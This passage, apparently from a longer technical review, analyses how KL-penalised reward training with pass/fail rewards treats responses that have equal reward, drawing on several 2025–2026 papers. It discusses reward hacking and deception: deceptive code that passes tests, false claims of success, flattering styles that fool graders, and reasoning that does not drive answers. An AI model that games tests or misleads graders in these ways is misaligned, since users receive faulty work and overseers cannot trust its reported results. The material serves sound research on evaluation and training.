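Here π(c) is the total probability of class c, and π(·|c) is the distribution among its members. Expected reward depends only on the class totals. Moving probability between members of a class increases the penalty without changing expected reward, so the best policy leaves the distribution within each class unchanged.

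Expected utility under π* is therefore the average of the class means under the reference policy, 4.5 for passing and −1.5 for failing, weighted by the new class probabilities. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each passing response by e² ≈ 7.39. The passing class then has a weight of 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 and the failing class has a weight of 0.6, so the probability of passing is 0.83. Expected utility is 0.83 × 4.5 + 0.17 × (−1.5), or 3.49 before rounding the probabilities. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the second model, which passes equally often but mostly by giving C.

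| β | Probability of passing | Probability of C | Expected utility | Expected utility if the reference policy favours C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.02 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 2.37 | −2.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 3.49 | −2.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 4.44 | −2.79 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.50 | −2.80 |

Training helps the first model's users on average, although it more than doubles the probability of the deceptive code. It harms the second model's users at every β. A developer who watched only the reward would see identical results for the two models.

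The same formula limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare response. At β = 0.5, every passing response becomes 2.08 times as likely as before, and as β approaches 0 the factor approaches 1/0.4 = 2.5. An excellent repair that the reference model writes once in a million attempts would therefore appear at most 2.5 times in a million after training. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on helping models explore unusual lines of reasoning, calls this effect low-density suppression. It also derives from the formula a growing concentration on responses that were already likely, but the formula doesn't produce this concentration among responses with equal reward.

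### The filtered model

Dymetman calls the limiting policy the *filtered model*. It is the reference policy restricted to passing responses, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. In the repair example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Among policies that produce only passing responses, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy, log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92.

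By the limit theorem, π* approaches the filtered model in three senses as β goes to 0. The probability of each response converges to its probability under the filtered model. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses, goes to 0. This distance equals the probability that π* still gives to failing responses, so it is 0.17 at β = 0.5. KL(filtered ‖ π*) also goes to 0. The reverse divergence, KL(π* ‖ filtered), is infinite for every positive β, because π* gives some probability to failing responses, which have zero probability under the filtered model.

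Training with the usual penalty amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*). The filtered model cannot replace π* in that expression, because a language model gives every response some probability, including those the filter removes, so the result would be infinite. When β is exactly 0, all policies that always pass score equally on the objective, but for any given alternative policy, the filtered model scores higher when β is positive and small enough.

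Dymetman also suggests choosing a target pass rate μ instead of β, because the same β has different effects on different models. If the reference model passes with probability q, the optimum has pass rate μ when

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − q)/q)

Reaching a 90 per cent pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10 per cent of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. The repair example requires β = 0.38, which gives an expected utility of 3.9.

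### How utility changes as the penalty weakens

A short calculation shows when weakening the penalty raises utility. Write λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty, and π_λ for the optimal policy. Its logarithm is log π_ref(y) + λ r(y) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the expected reward E[r], so the probability of each response changes at the rate π_λ(y)(r(y) − E[r]). Multiplying by utility and adding over responses gives

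dE[u]/dλ = E[ur] − E[u]E[r] = Cov(r, u)

Expected utility therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and utility under the current policy. Reward is constant within a class, so replacing each response's utility with the mean utility of its class leaves the covariance unchanged. The 68 per cent of the variance in utility that lies within classes does not affect this rate.

For a pass/fail reward with pass probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two classes' mean utilities. In the repair example, it starts at 0.4 × 0.6 × 6 = 1.44 and has fallen to 0.84 at β = 0.5. The class means stay fixed as β changes, so the covariance never changes sign, and the optimum's expected utility either rises throughout or falls throughout. It can rise and then fall only if there are at least three reward classes, for instance when the class with the middle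 reward has the highest mean utility and the class with the top reward has the lowest.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for the whole change instead of its rate. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of y. Then

E[u] under π* − E[u] under π_ref = Cov(u, w), calculated under π_ref

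This follows because the average of uw under the reference policy equals the average of u under π*, and the average of w is 1. In the repair example at β = 0.5, w is 2.08 for passing responses and 0.28 for failing ones. The covariance of u and w is 2.59, which equals the rise in the average of u from 0.90 to 3.49. Multiplying the initial rate of 1.44 by λ = 2 gives 2.88, which overestimates the rise because the rate falls as λ increases.

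The finite version lets developers forecast the effect of training from the reference model's responses alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than a thousand responses per prompt usually gave a stable estimate of the gain in reward, though small values of β required more. To forecast utility the same way, someone would have to judge how good the sampled responses are, including several from the same reward class.

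### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* raises reward without training. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the developer breaks ties at random, this also preserves the reference policy's probability ratios between responses with equal reward. Suppose the highest reward in the sample belongs to class c. The sampled members of c are independent draws from the reference policy restricted to c, so a random choice among them has that same distribution.

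With n = 4, the chance that at least one repair passes is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87, and expected utility is 3.72. For a pass/fail reward, the best-of-n distribution is exactly the KL-penalised optimum for some β (0.43 when n = 4), because policies with the same ratios within each of the two classes can differ only in their pass rate. Breaking ties by keeping the first response drawn preserves those ratios, as a random choice does, but breaking them by content does not. If C were the shortest repair and the developer kept the shortest one that passed, users would get C in 34 per cent of cases instead of 22.

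Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods by how much reward they gained for a given KL divergence from the starting model, using a summarising task and a safety task, both with learned reward models. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum at every n from 1 to 10,000. Group-relative training (GRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

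Under a pass/fail reward, such a shortfall can only come from changes within classes, because the pass rate fixes the between-class part of the KL divergence. A repair model that reached a pass rate of 0.83 while keeping the ratios within each class would have a divergence of 0.39. If it put all its passing probability on C, the divergence would be 1.55. The learned rewards in these experiments took many values, so some of the shortfall may instead have come from a poor division of probability between classes.

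Results with pass/fail rewards support the same conclusion. Dymetman cites several findings that trained models give a correct answer more often on the first attempt but sometimes solve fewer problems than the starting model when both get many attempts. The exact optimum cannot produce this pattern, because it makes every passing response more likely and so raises the chance of success for any number of attempts. The trained models must therefore differ from the exact optimum.

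### When the model cannot keep the ratios

The derivation of π* allowed any probability distribution over responses. A real model computes its probabilities from a fixed set of parameters, so it may be unable to produce some distributions. Dymetman examines this with an experiment small enough to calculate exactly. Each response is a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols are the same, which is true of nine sequences. In the reference model, each symbol depends on all the earlier ones, and about 35 per cent of the sequences it generates pass. In the trained model, the third symbol can depend only on the second.

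Dymetman then trained this restricted model by gradient ascent for a range of values of β, using exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. At β = 0.5 the model still spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2 it gave 97 per cent to three of them: 63 per cent to 000, 20 per cent to 111 and 14 per cent to 222. At β = 0.1 it gave 97 per cent to 000, and at β = 0.01 it gave 99.6 per cent. The filtered model gives a total of about 49 per cent to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At small β, the trained model's total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although another model in the same restricted family comes within about 0.37.

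Dymetman's explanation is that a model can easily learn to write one valid sequence, but matching the reference proportions across all valid sequences requires it to coordinate distant symbols. A small β gives overwhelming weight to the pass rate, so training moves towards concentrated policies that achieve a high pass rate.

The experiment shows two separate losses of variety. A restricted model that always passes must make its third symbol equal to its first while using only the second, so each second symbol can follow only one first symbol. Such a model can write at most three different sequences. This explains the loss of the other six, but not the collapse from three to one. A model that copies the previous symbol each time also always passes, and it can keep 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions. This policy is closer to the reference policy than one that always writes 000,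 so it has a higher value on the penalised objective, but gradient ascent did not reach it.

In a further run that supports this reading, Dymetman removed the restriction so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly. Training still concentrated the model on few outputs when β was small. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced this concentration, so the result depended on the path training took.

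Dymetman proposes minimising KL(filtered ‖ π) instead, which is finite and favours models that cover all the valid outputs. In the toy experiment, the restricted model with the lowest divergence by this measure passes only 39 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent before training. Keeping the variety therefore means losing nearly all of the gain in reward, at least for a model this limited.

### Why gradient steps favour the likelier response

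Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the route itself. They consider a policy that gives each outcome an adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Gradient ascent on expected reward, in very small steps, then changes the ratio between outcomes i and j at the rate

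d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here a_i is the *advantage* of outcome i, its reward minus the current expected reward. Two passing responses have the same advantage, 1 − P, where P is the probability of passing. But each response's own probability multiplies the update to its score, so their log-ratio changes at the rate (1 − P)(p_i − p_j), in favour of the more likely response. In the repair example, B starts with probability 0.20 and A with 0.10, so the initial rate is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 in favour of B.

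The paper's abstract says the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, which would leave the log-ratio between tied responses unchanged. That describes an update that multiplies each probability by an exponential of its reward. The theorem's equation is the correct one for ordinary gradient ascent on scores.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable even when rewards are equal, and describe the leading outcome's growth as exponential. But their argument for exponential growth assumes that the advantage does not shrink. Under a pass/fail reward, the advantage of a passing response is the probability of failure, which falls towards 0 during training, so the drift slows as the model improves. A KL penalty also counteracts the drift. Once the ratio of B's probability to A's exceeds its reference value of 2, B has the larger penalty, and with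 exact gradients and an unrestricted policy the ratio eventually returns to 2. If β is small, this effect is weak, and training may stop before the ratio has returned.

In their experiments, the collapse was nearly complete. One task had two equally rewarded destinations on a grid, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. If all routes had started equally likely and training had kept their ratios, a sixth of the successful runs would have ended at the second destination. The policy trained with GRPO found both destinations early but then went to the first almost every time, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. Sinha and colleagues also trained language models on three reasoning tasks with many admissible answers. Samples from the GRPO-trained models recovered 16, 32 and 10 per cent of the admissible answers. When the researchers divided each reward by how often that answer occurred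 in the group, the figures were 44, 90 and 61 per cent. Both methods used the same number of samples and started from the same rewards, so the difference came from the learning rule.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a simple task. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2 and gave both answers a reward of 1. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model gave more often. They attribute this to the objective, whose optimum never moves probability towards the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. That explains why 1 would stay ahead, but it explains a total collapse only if the starting model almost never answered 2. It cannot explain any run that settled on 2, because the answer that was less likely at the start became the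 more likely one.

The penalty that developers program may also differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses and often add the estimate directly to the loss. When the software differentiates the loss, it ignores how changing the policy changes which responses appear. With the simplest estimator, the penalty's gradient then averages to zero, so the penalty has no average effect whatever the value of β. The estimator in common versions of GRPO does have an average effect, but not the one that the stated objective requires.

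GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO may in effect have used the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The optimal policy would then be π_ref(y) multiplied by β/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add to 1. This changes how much probability moves between classes. At β = 0.5, the repair model would pass with probability 0.76 instead of 0.83. It does not by itself favour one passing response over another, because the multiplier depends only on the reward, so A, B and C would still be in the ratio 1:2:1.

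### Tied groups and selected samples

In group-relative training, if all the responses in a group pass or all fail, each has an advantage of zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. For example, if a group contains five copies of A and three of C, which have equal reward, the model learns nothing about the difference between them.

Groups in which every response gets the same reward become common as training succeeds. With pass probability p and groups of eight, the chance of such a tie is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. For the repair model, this chance is 2 per cent at the start, when p = 0.4, and rises to 23 per cent when p = 0.83 and 92 per cent when p = 0.99.

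Mixed groups produce an update, but it depends on which responses the trainer drew. Suppose a group of four contains B twice, C once and F once. The average reward is 0.75, so each passing response has an advantage of 0.58 and F has −1.73. The update reinforces B and C but does not act directly on A, because A was not drawn. A response with probability 0.10 is missing from 43 per cent of groups of eight, and one with probability 0.001 is missing from more than 99 per cent.

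Ties cause a different difficulty for methods that train only on the best samples. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) builds on one of these, the *cross-entropy method*, which draws a batch of samples, sets a threshold at the lowest score in a chosen top fraction, and refits the model to every sample that scores at or above the threshold. With ten repairs and a top fraction of one fifth, the threshold is the score of the second-ranked repair. If four repairs pass, the threshold is 1 and the method keeps all four instead of two. If only one passes, the threshold is 0, so the method trains on all ten repairs, including the nine that failed.

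The method of de Vries and colleagues instead keeps a fixed number from each small batch, for example three out of six. This avoids the oversized selection, but if five of the six pass, something other than the reward has to determine which two to drop. Their analysis assumes a strict ranking, which a pass/fail reward does not provide. Choosing at random preserves the reference ratios on average. Software that leaves tied responses in storage order would favour older or newer ones regardless of quality.

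Even random selection becomes unreliable when the trainer repeats it. Suppose a model starts with the filtered shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the trainer repeatedly draws ten repairs and refits the model to the exact proportions in the sample. There is a 6 per cent chance that the first ten contain no A, in which case the model never produces A again. Eventually the model produces only one response, and the chance that it is A, B or C equals that response's initial share. Biologists call this process neutral drift when it happens to genes in a population. Averaged over many runs, expected utility stays at 4.5, but each run ends at 10, 6 or −4. Real training drifts less, because a neural network never fits a sample so exactly and a penalty towards the reference policy helps restore lost responses.

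### What decides utility inside a class

In every row below, the model always passes the tests and its expected reward is 1.

| How the passing responses share the probability | A | B | C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original reference ratios | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| In the ratios of a reference policy that favours C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.8 |
| Equally | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
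| All on B, the likeliest at the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| All on C, by an accident of sampling | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4.0 |

The reference policy has the clearest influence, and developers can change it before reward training begins. If further training on good examples lowered the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.05 and raised that of A from 0.10 to 0.15, the mean utility of the passing class would rise from 4.5 to 6.25, with no change in the tests or the pass rate.

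Two methods for preserving variety aim for the equal shares in the third row. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the answer's frequency. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to high-reward answers that the reference policy rarely gives, just large enough to cancel their initial disadvantage. Equal shares would lower expected utility from 4.5 to 4.0 for the first reference policy and raise it from −2.8 to 4.0 for the second. Both methods protect unusual high-reward answers whether their utility is high or low.

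The model family determines which divisions are possible. In Dymetman's experiment, for example, the restricted model could write at most three sequences if it was to pass every time. Concentration is not always harmful. Users here would benefit if the model settled on B, but the same process would lead the second model to C.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up producing different responses because of chance in sampling. Researchers could estimate how much of a result was due to chance by repeating the run with new seeds and reading the responses. Comparing rewards might not reveal the differences, because all the runs could finish with the same reward.

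## How pass/fail scoring gives unequal responses the same reward

In the repair example, response E fixes part of the fault, while F fixes nothing and claims success, yet both receive a reward of 0. Suppose the test suite contains 20 tests, of which E passes 17 and F passes 3. These counts distinguish the two responses, but the tie arises because the developers keep only whether each count reaches the cutoff of 20.

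### One cutoff on a graded quality

Write S(y) for the score of a response and τ for the cutoff. The reward is

r(y) = 1 if S(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

However many values S can take, the reward divides responses into at most two classes. With a cutoff of 60 on a mark out of 100, responses marked 61 and 98 get the same reward, and so do responses marked 2 and 59. The rewards for marks of 59 and 61 differ as much as the rewards for 0 and 100. Moving the cutoff only changes which differences the reward hides. If the developers required 10 passed tests instead of 20, E would no longer tie with F, but it would tie with the sound repair A.

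A, B and C all pass 20 tests, so they would tie even without a cutoff. The developers can separate E from F just by keeping the count of passed tests, but to separate the deceptive code C from A, they have to check something that the tests leave out.

### What a third grade reveals

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied cutoffs in the case where a language model grades responses on several criteria and reports a pass or a fail on each. Cole assumes that every verdict comes from a score that the grader does not report. For response i and criterion j, this score is

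S_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

Here θ_i is a factor that all the criteria share, the *loading* λ_j is how strongly criterion j depends on it, and ε_ij is random noise. The factor and the noise are both normally distributed. The verdict is a pass if S_ij exceeds the criterion's cutoff τ_j. The score, which Cole calls latent, describes the grader and is not the latent utility u. Cole does not claim that the shared factor measures real quality.

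Now stretch the scores about the cutoff by a positive factor d:

S′ = τ + d(S − τ)

With d = 1.5, a score 2 points above or below the cutoff moves to 3 points away on the same side. No score crosses the cutoff, so no verdict changes. Suppose the scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and the cutoff is 6. The stretch raises the mean to 7.5 and the standard deviation to 3. The pass rate stays at 69 per cent because the mean is still half a standard deviation above the cutoff.

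Adding a second cutoff reveals the change. If scores between 4 and 6 count as "partly met" and scores below 4 as "not met", the stretch raises the share of "not met" scores from 7 to 12 per cent.

This works for any stretch because a normal distribution has only two unknowns, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. The share of responses above one cutoff τ₁ determines the ratio (τ₁ − μ)/σ, but many pairs of μ and σ give the same ratio. The share above a second cutoff τ₂ determines (τ₂ − μ)/σ. Subtracting the first ratio from the second leaves (τ₂ − τ₁)/σ, which gives σ and then μ if the cutoffs stay fixed. Any stretch other than d = 1 therefore changes at least one of the two shares.

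If we don't assume normal distributions, a third grade guarantees much less. For example, a policy could raise every 4.1 to a 5.9 without changing any grades.

Cole tested the idea on grades from real training runs. In these runs, a 4-billion-parameter model answered mathematics problems from MATH and university science problems from SciBench. A fixed 27-billion-parameter language model graded each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria, such as presentation and soundness. For each dataset, Cole estimated the cutoffs, loadings and noise from 8,192 early responses, then stretched the fitted scores of one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases across the two datasets.

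In all 14 cases, the pass/fail verdicts had exactly the same distribution before and after the stretch, as the algebra guarantees. The distributions of three-grade verdicts differed by a total variation distance of 0.02 to 0.11. Given 1,024 responses, a statistical test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent detected the difference at least 96.5 per cent of the time. A working monitor would do worse because it would have to estimate the two distributions, whereas Cole gave the test the exact ones.

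A stretch doesn't change any pass/fail reward, so training on those rewards neither encourages nor discourages it. A stretch could still change what users receive, but something other than those rewards would have to cause it.

### A change that even finer scores miss

Cole also describes a change that raises the reward but can't be detected from any number of grades. If something adds δλ_j to the score on every criterion j, the new score is λ_j(θ_i + δ) + ε_ij, which is exactly the score of a response whose shared factor is higher by δ. Cole compares this to a flattering style that the grader mistakes for competence on every criterion.

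To show how much such a change could hide, Cole constructed two policies on the fitted MATH model. In one, the shared factor rises. In the other, it falls, but a boost of this form makes up the difference on every criterion. With seven criteria and three grades each, there are 2,187 possible combinations of grades, and each is as common under one policy as under the other. Yet Cole's fitted link between the shared factor and correct answers implies that the policies' accuracies differ by 18.25 percentage points. Even continuous scores would have identical distributions under the two policies, so the cutoffs do not cause this loss of information.

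Nobody has seen training produce such a pair. Cole did ten training runs with a reward that favoured presentation and penalised soundness, and all ten changed the verdicts in ways that the model of ordinary improvement could not explain. Four searches through stored responses found no exact, naturally occurring example either. In one of them, selecting for presentation alone raised presentation by 6.2 points and accuracy by 5.7, so better-looking answers were also more often right.

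The model of the grader is uncertain. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that the grader marked on four criteria, the model predicted changes in the verdicts less well than the assumption that nothing changed. Cole suggests that different clinical tasks may move the criteria separately, whereas in the model one factor moves them together. The model fitted better on MATH and SciBench, but the estimated cutoffs drifted more than sampling noise explains, and the argument for a third grade depends on fixed cutoffs. Nobody compared the grader with human judges. The theorem about stretches holds regardless, but how far it describes real graders is unknown.

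### Right answers with unsound reasoning

The two answers that reduce 16/64 to 1/4 get the same reward because the check covers only the last line. The same happens on a large scale when developers train models to reason before answering but reward only the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle and examined its written reasoning before and after training.

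One of the researchers' two measures, *causal importance*, captures whether the model uses its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability hardly changes, the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

*Sufficiency* measures whether a reader could reach an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times.

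Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a matrix transformation task, the model answered correctly more often, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

Grading the answer on a finer scale would not separate such responses. The scoring rules in these tasks could give any mark from 0 to 1, but the mark depended only on the answer.

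For some purposes the lost distinction doesn't matter. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer the same puzzles directly, without reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate than the direct models. On tasks where both measures had ended low, the direct models were about 5 points more accurate on average. The reasoning on those tasks contributed nothing to the answer, so its vagueness matters only to a user who reads it to check the answer or learn the method.

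Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The model could therefore write more informative reasoning without losing accuracy, but the original reward gave it no incentive to.

Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. The answer that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s could do well on both, because it does get 1/4 by that method and a reader could follow the steps to the same result.

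*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for checking only the answer, although its own method also penalizes false steps. A fixed rule depends on no other model, so the trained model cannot raise its reward by exploiting another model's errors, as it could with a learned grader that marks each step. The rule also takes little compute, and its result is hard to dispute when, for example, the response and the reference answer are both 1/4.

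### Admitting ignorance and guessing wrong

Response D, in which the model admits that it found no repair, and response F, a false claim, both receive 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of tie helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods.

If a correct answer earns 1 and every other response, including "I don't know", earns 0, then a guess that is right with probability p earns p on average. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 on average.

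Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

They propose to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average

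p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the stated confidence threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

Ordinary pass/fail scoring is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer scores no lower than giving no answer. This works well when a program tests every proposed proof and discards the failures, because a wrong proposal wastes only a little computing time and an occasional lucky guess is valuable. It works much less well when a patient asks about a drug dose, because a wrong answer could harm them.

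The penalty separates D from F, but it can now rank E below D, although E has a utility of 3 and D has a utility of 0. Suppose that t = 0.5 and that every repair that fails the tests counts as a wrong answer. D then receives 0, while the partial repair E and the false claim F both receive −1. Under the reference policy, this penalty raises the share of the variance in utility that the reward accounts for from 32 to only 33 per cent. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories ignore differences in the size of errors.

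### Rewards that also score stated confidence

A model can also state how sure it is instead of choosing between an answer and silence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

r = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. The reward for a wrong answer now depends on the stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 gets −0.81, and one given with a confidence of 0.1 gets −0.01.

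If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the reported probability q equals p. The squared term then averages p(1 − p), so the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability honestly.

Some measures of forecasts lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

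Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. To measure *calibration error*, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
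|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Pass/fail training reduced calibration error on the trained task because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. Calibration worsened on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. A reward that scored confidence nearly removed the error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but substantial error remained on the other datasets. Prompting the pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

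Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a worse trade-off between calibration and accuracy on harder problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. During pass/fail training, its average confidence on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still solved fewer than half of them. Damani and colleagues' reward improved calibration on these problems but lowered accuracy from 40.0 to 32.8 per cent.

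This does not contradict the proof that a model can report honest confidence without losing accuracy, because the proof describes only the best response, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, the updates that improve accuracy and calibration conflict.

Their remedy keeps the two signals apart. One reward, for correctness, adjusts only the reasoning and the answer, and another adjusts only the stated confidence. Accuracy on the 2024 problems was then 41.6 per cent. Across five mathematics benchmarks the methods compare as follows:

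| Training | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Combined reward for answer and confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |

On average, then, the combined reward cost less than one point of accuracy, and the loss on the 2024 problems was unusually large.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

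Programmers can have people review the code that passed a test suite to find out how much it varies in quality. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes. Even when the code worked, the model had often written too few tests, broken formatting rules or made the code hard to maintain.

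The second study used real maintainers and smaller changes. METR (2026) took patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score patches for 500 reported faults in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

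Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, reviewers would still not have accepted about half of the model patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under review than under the tests.

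The reasons for rejection ranged in seriousness from poor style, to breaking other parts of the program, to failing to fix the reported fault. In the repair example, poor style resembles the difference between A and B, and failing to fix the fault resembles the difference between A and C. The test reward also does not reflect improvements among passing patches. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

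The maintainers also apply a cutoff when they accept or reject a patch. They rejected about a third of the human patches but rated about 85 per cent of all the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to an acceptable change, so many of the rejected patches needed only minor work. When METR repeated the comparison and counted patches that were at least four fifths of the way there as passing, the models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests.

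The tests were more reliable when they failed a patch. The 31 failed patches addressed 27 faults, and the tests had rejected a valid repair for only one of those faults.

The size of the gap depends on the conditions. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. The study covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the share of rejected patches may differ for later models.

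Tests also have advantages over reviewers. A program can run them on thousands of patches during training, and a reliable suite gives the same result for the same patch every time, while these maintainers rejected a third of the work that their own projects had accepted. Poor style hardly matters in a script that someone will run once and delete, so leaving style out of the reward does little harm there. But a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault is still a problem for that user.

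## Unseen attributes, weighted sums and averaged raters

A test suite gives the same reward to two patches that differ only in ways the tests do not check. Other rewards also create ties, including rewards that take many values and have no cutoff, because a scoring procedure may cover only part of a response, add up marks that were informative separately, or average the judgements of people who disagree.

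### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Write φ(y) for the features of response y that the scoring procedure observes. The reward is then

r(y) = f(φ(y))

If φ(y) = φ(y′), the two responses get the same reward for any f, however much they differ in other ways. Suppose a first-aid answer can have at most ten sentences and its reward is the number of steps it gives. An answer with six steps and four warnings about common mistakes gets a reward of 6, and so does an answer with six steps and four sentences of padding.

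Training makes warnings rarer even though the reward does not depend on them. Among answers with six steps, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective keeps the original proportions of answers with and without warnings. But training also moves probability from six-step answers to answers with more steps. Each answer has ten sentences, so one with ten steps has no room for a warning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. Utility U(s) and a constraint function C(s) are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so raising any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value b_i. The designer gives the system a proxy that increases with some of the attributes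 and omits at least one, and the system raises this proxy as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly frees some of the resource, which the system can use to increase an attribute in the proxy. That raises the proxy, so the system had not finished optimising.

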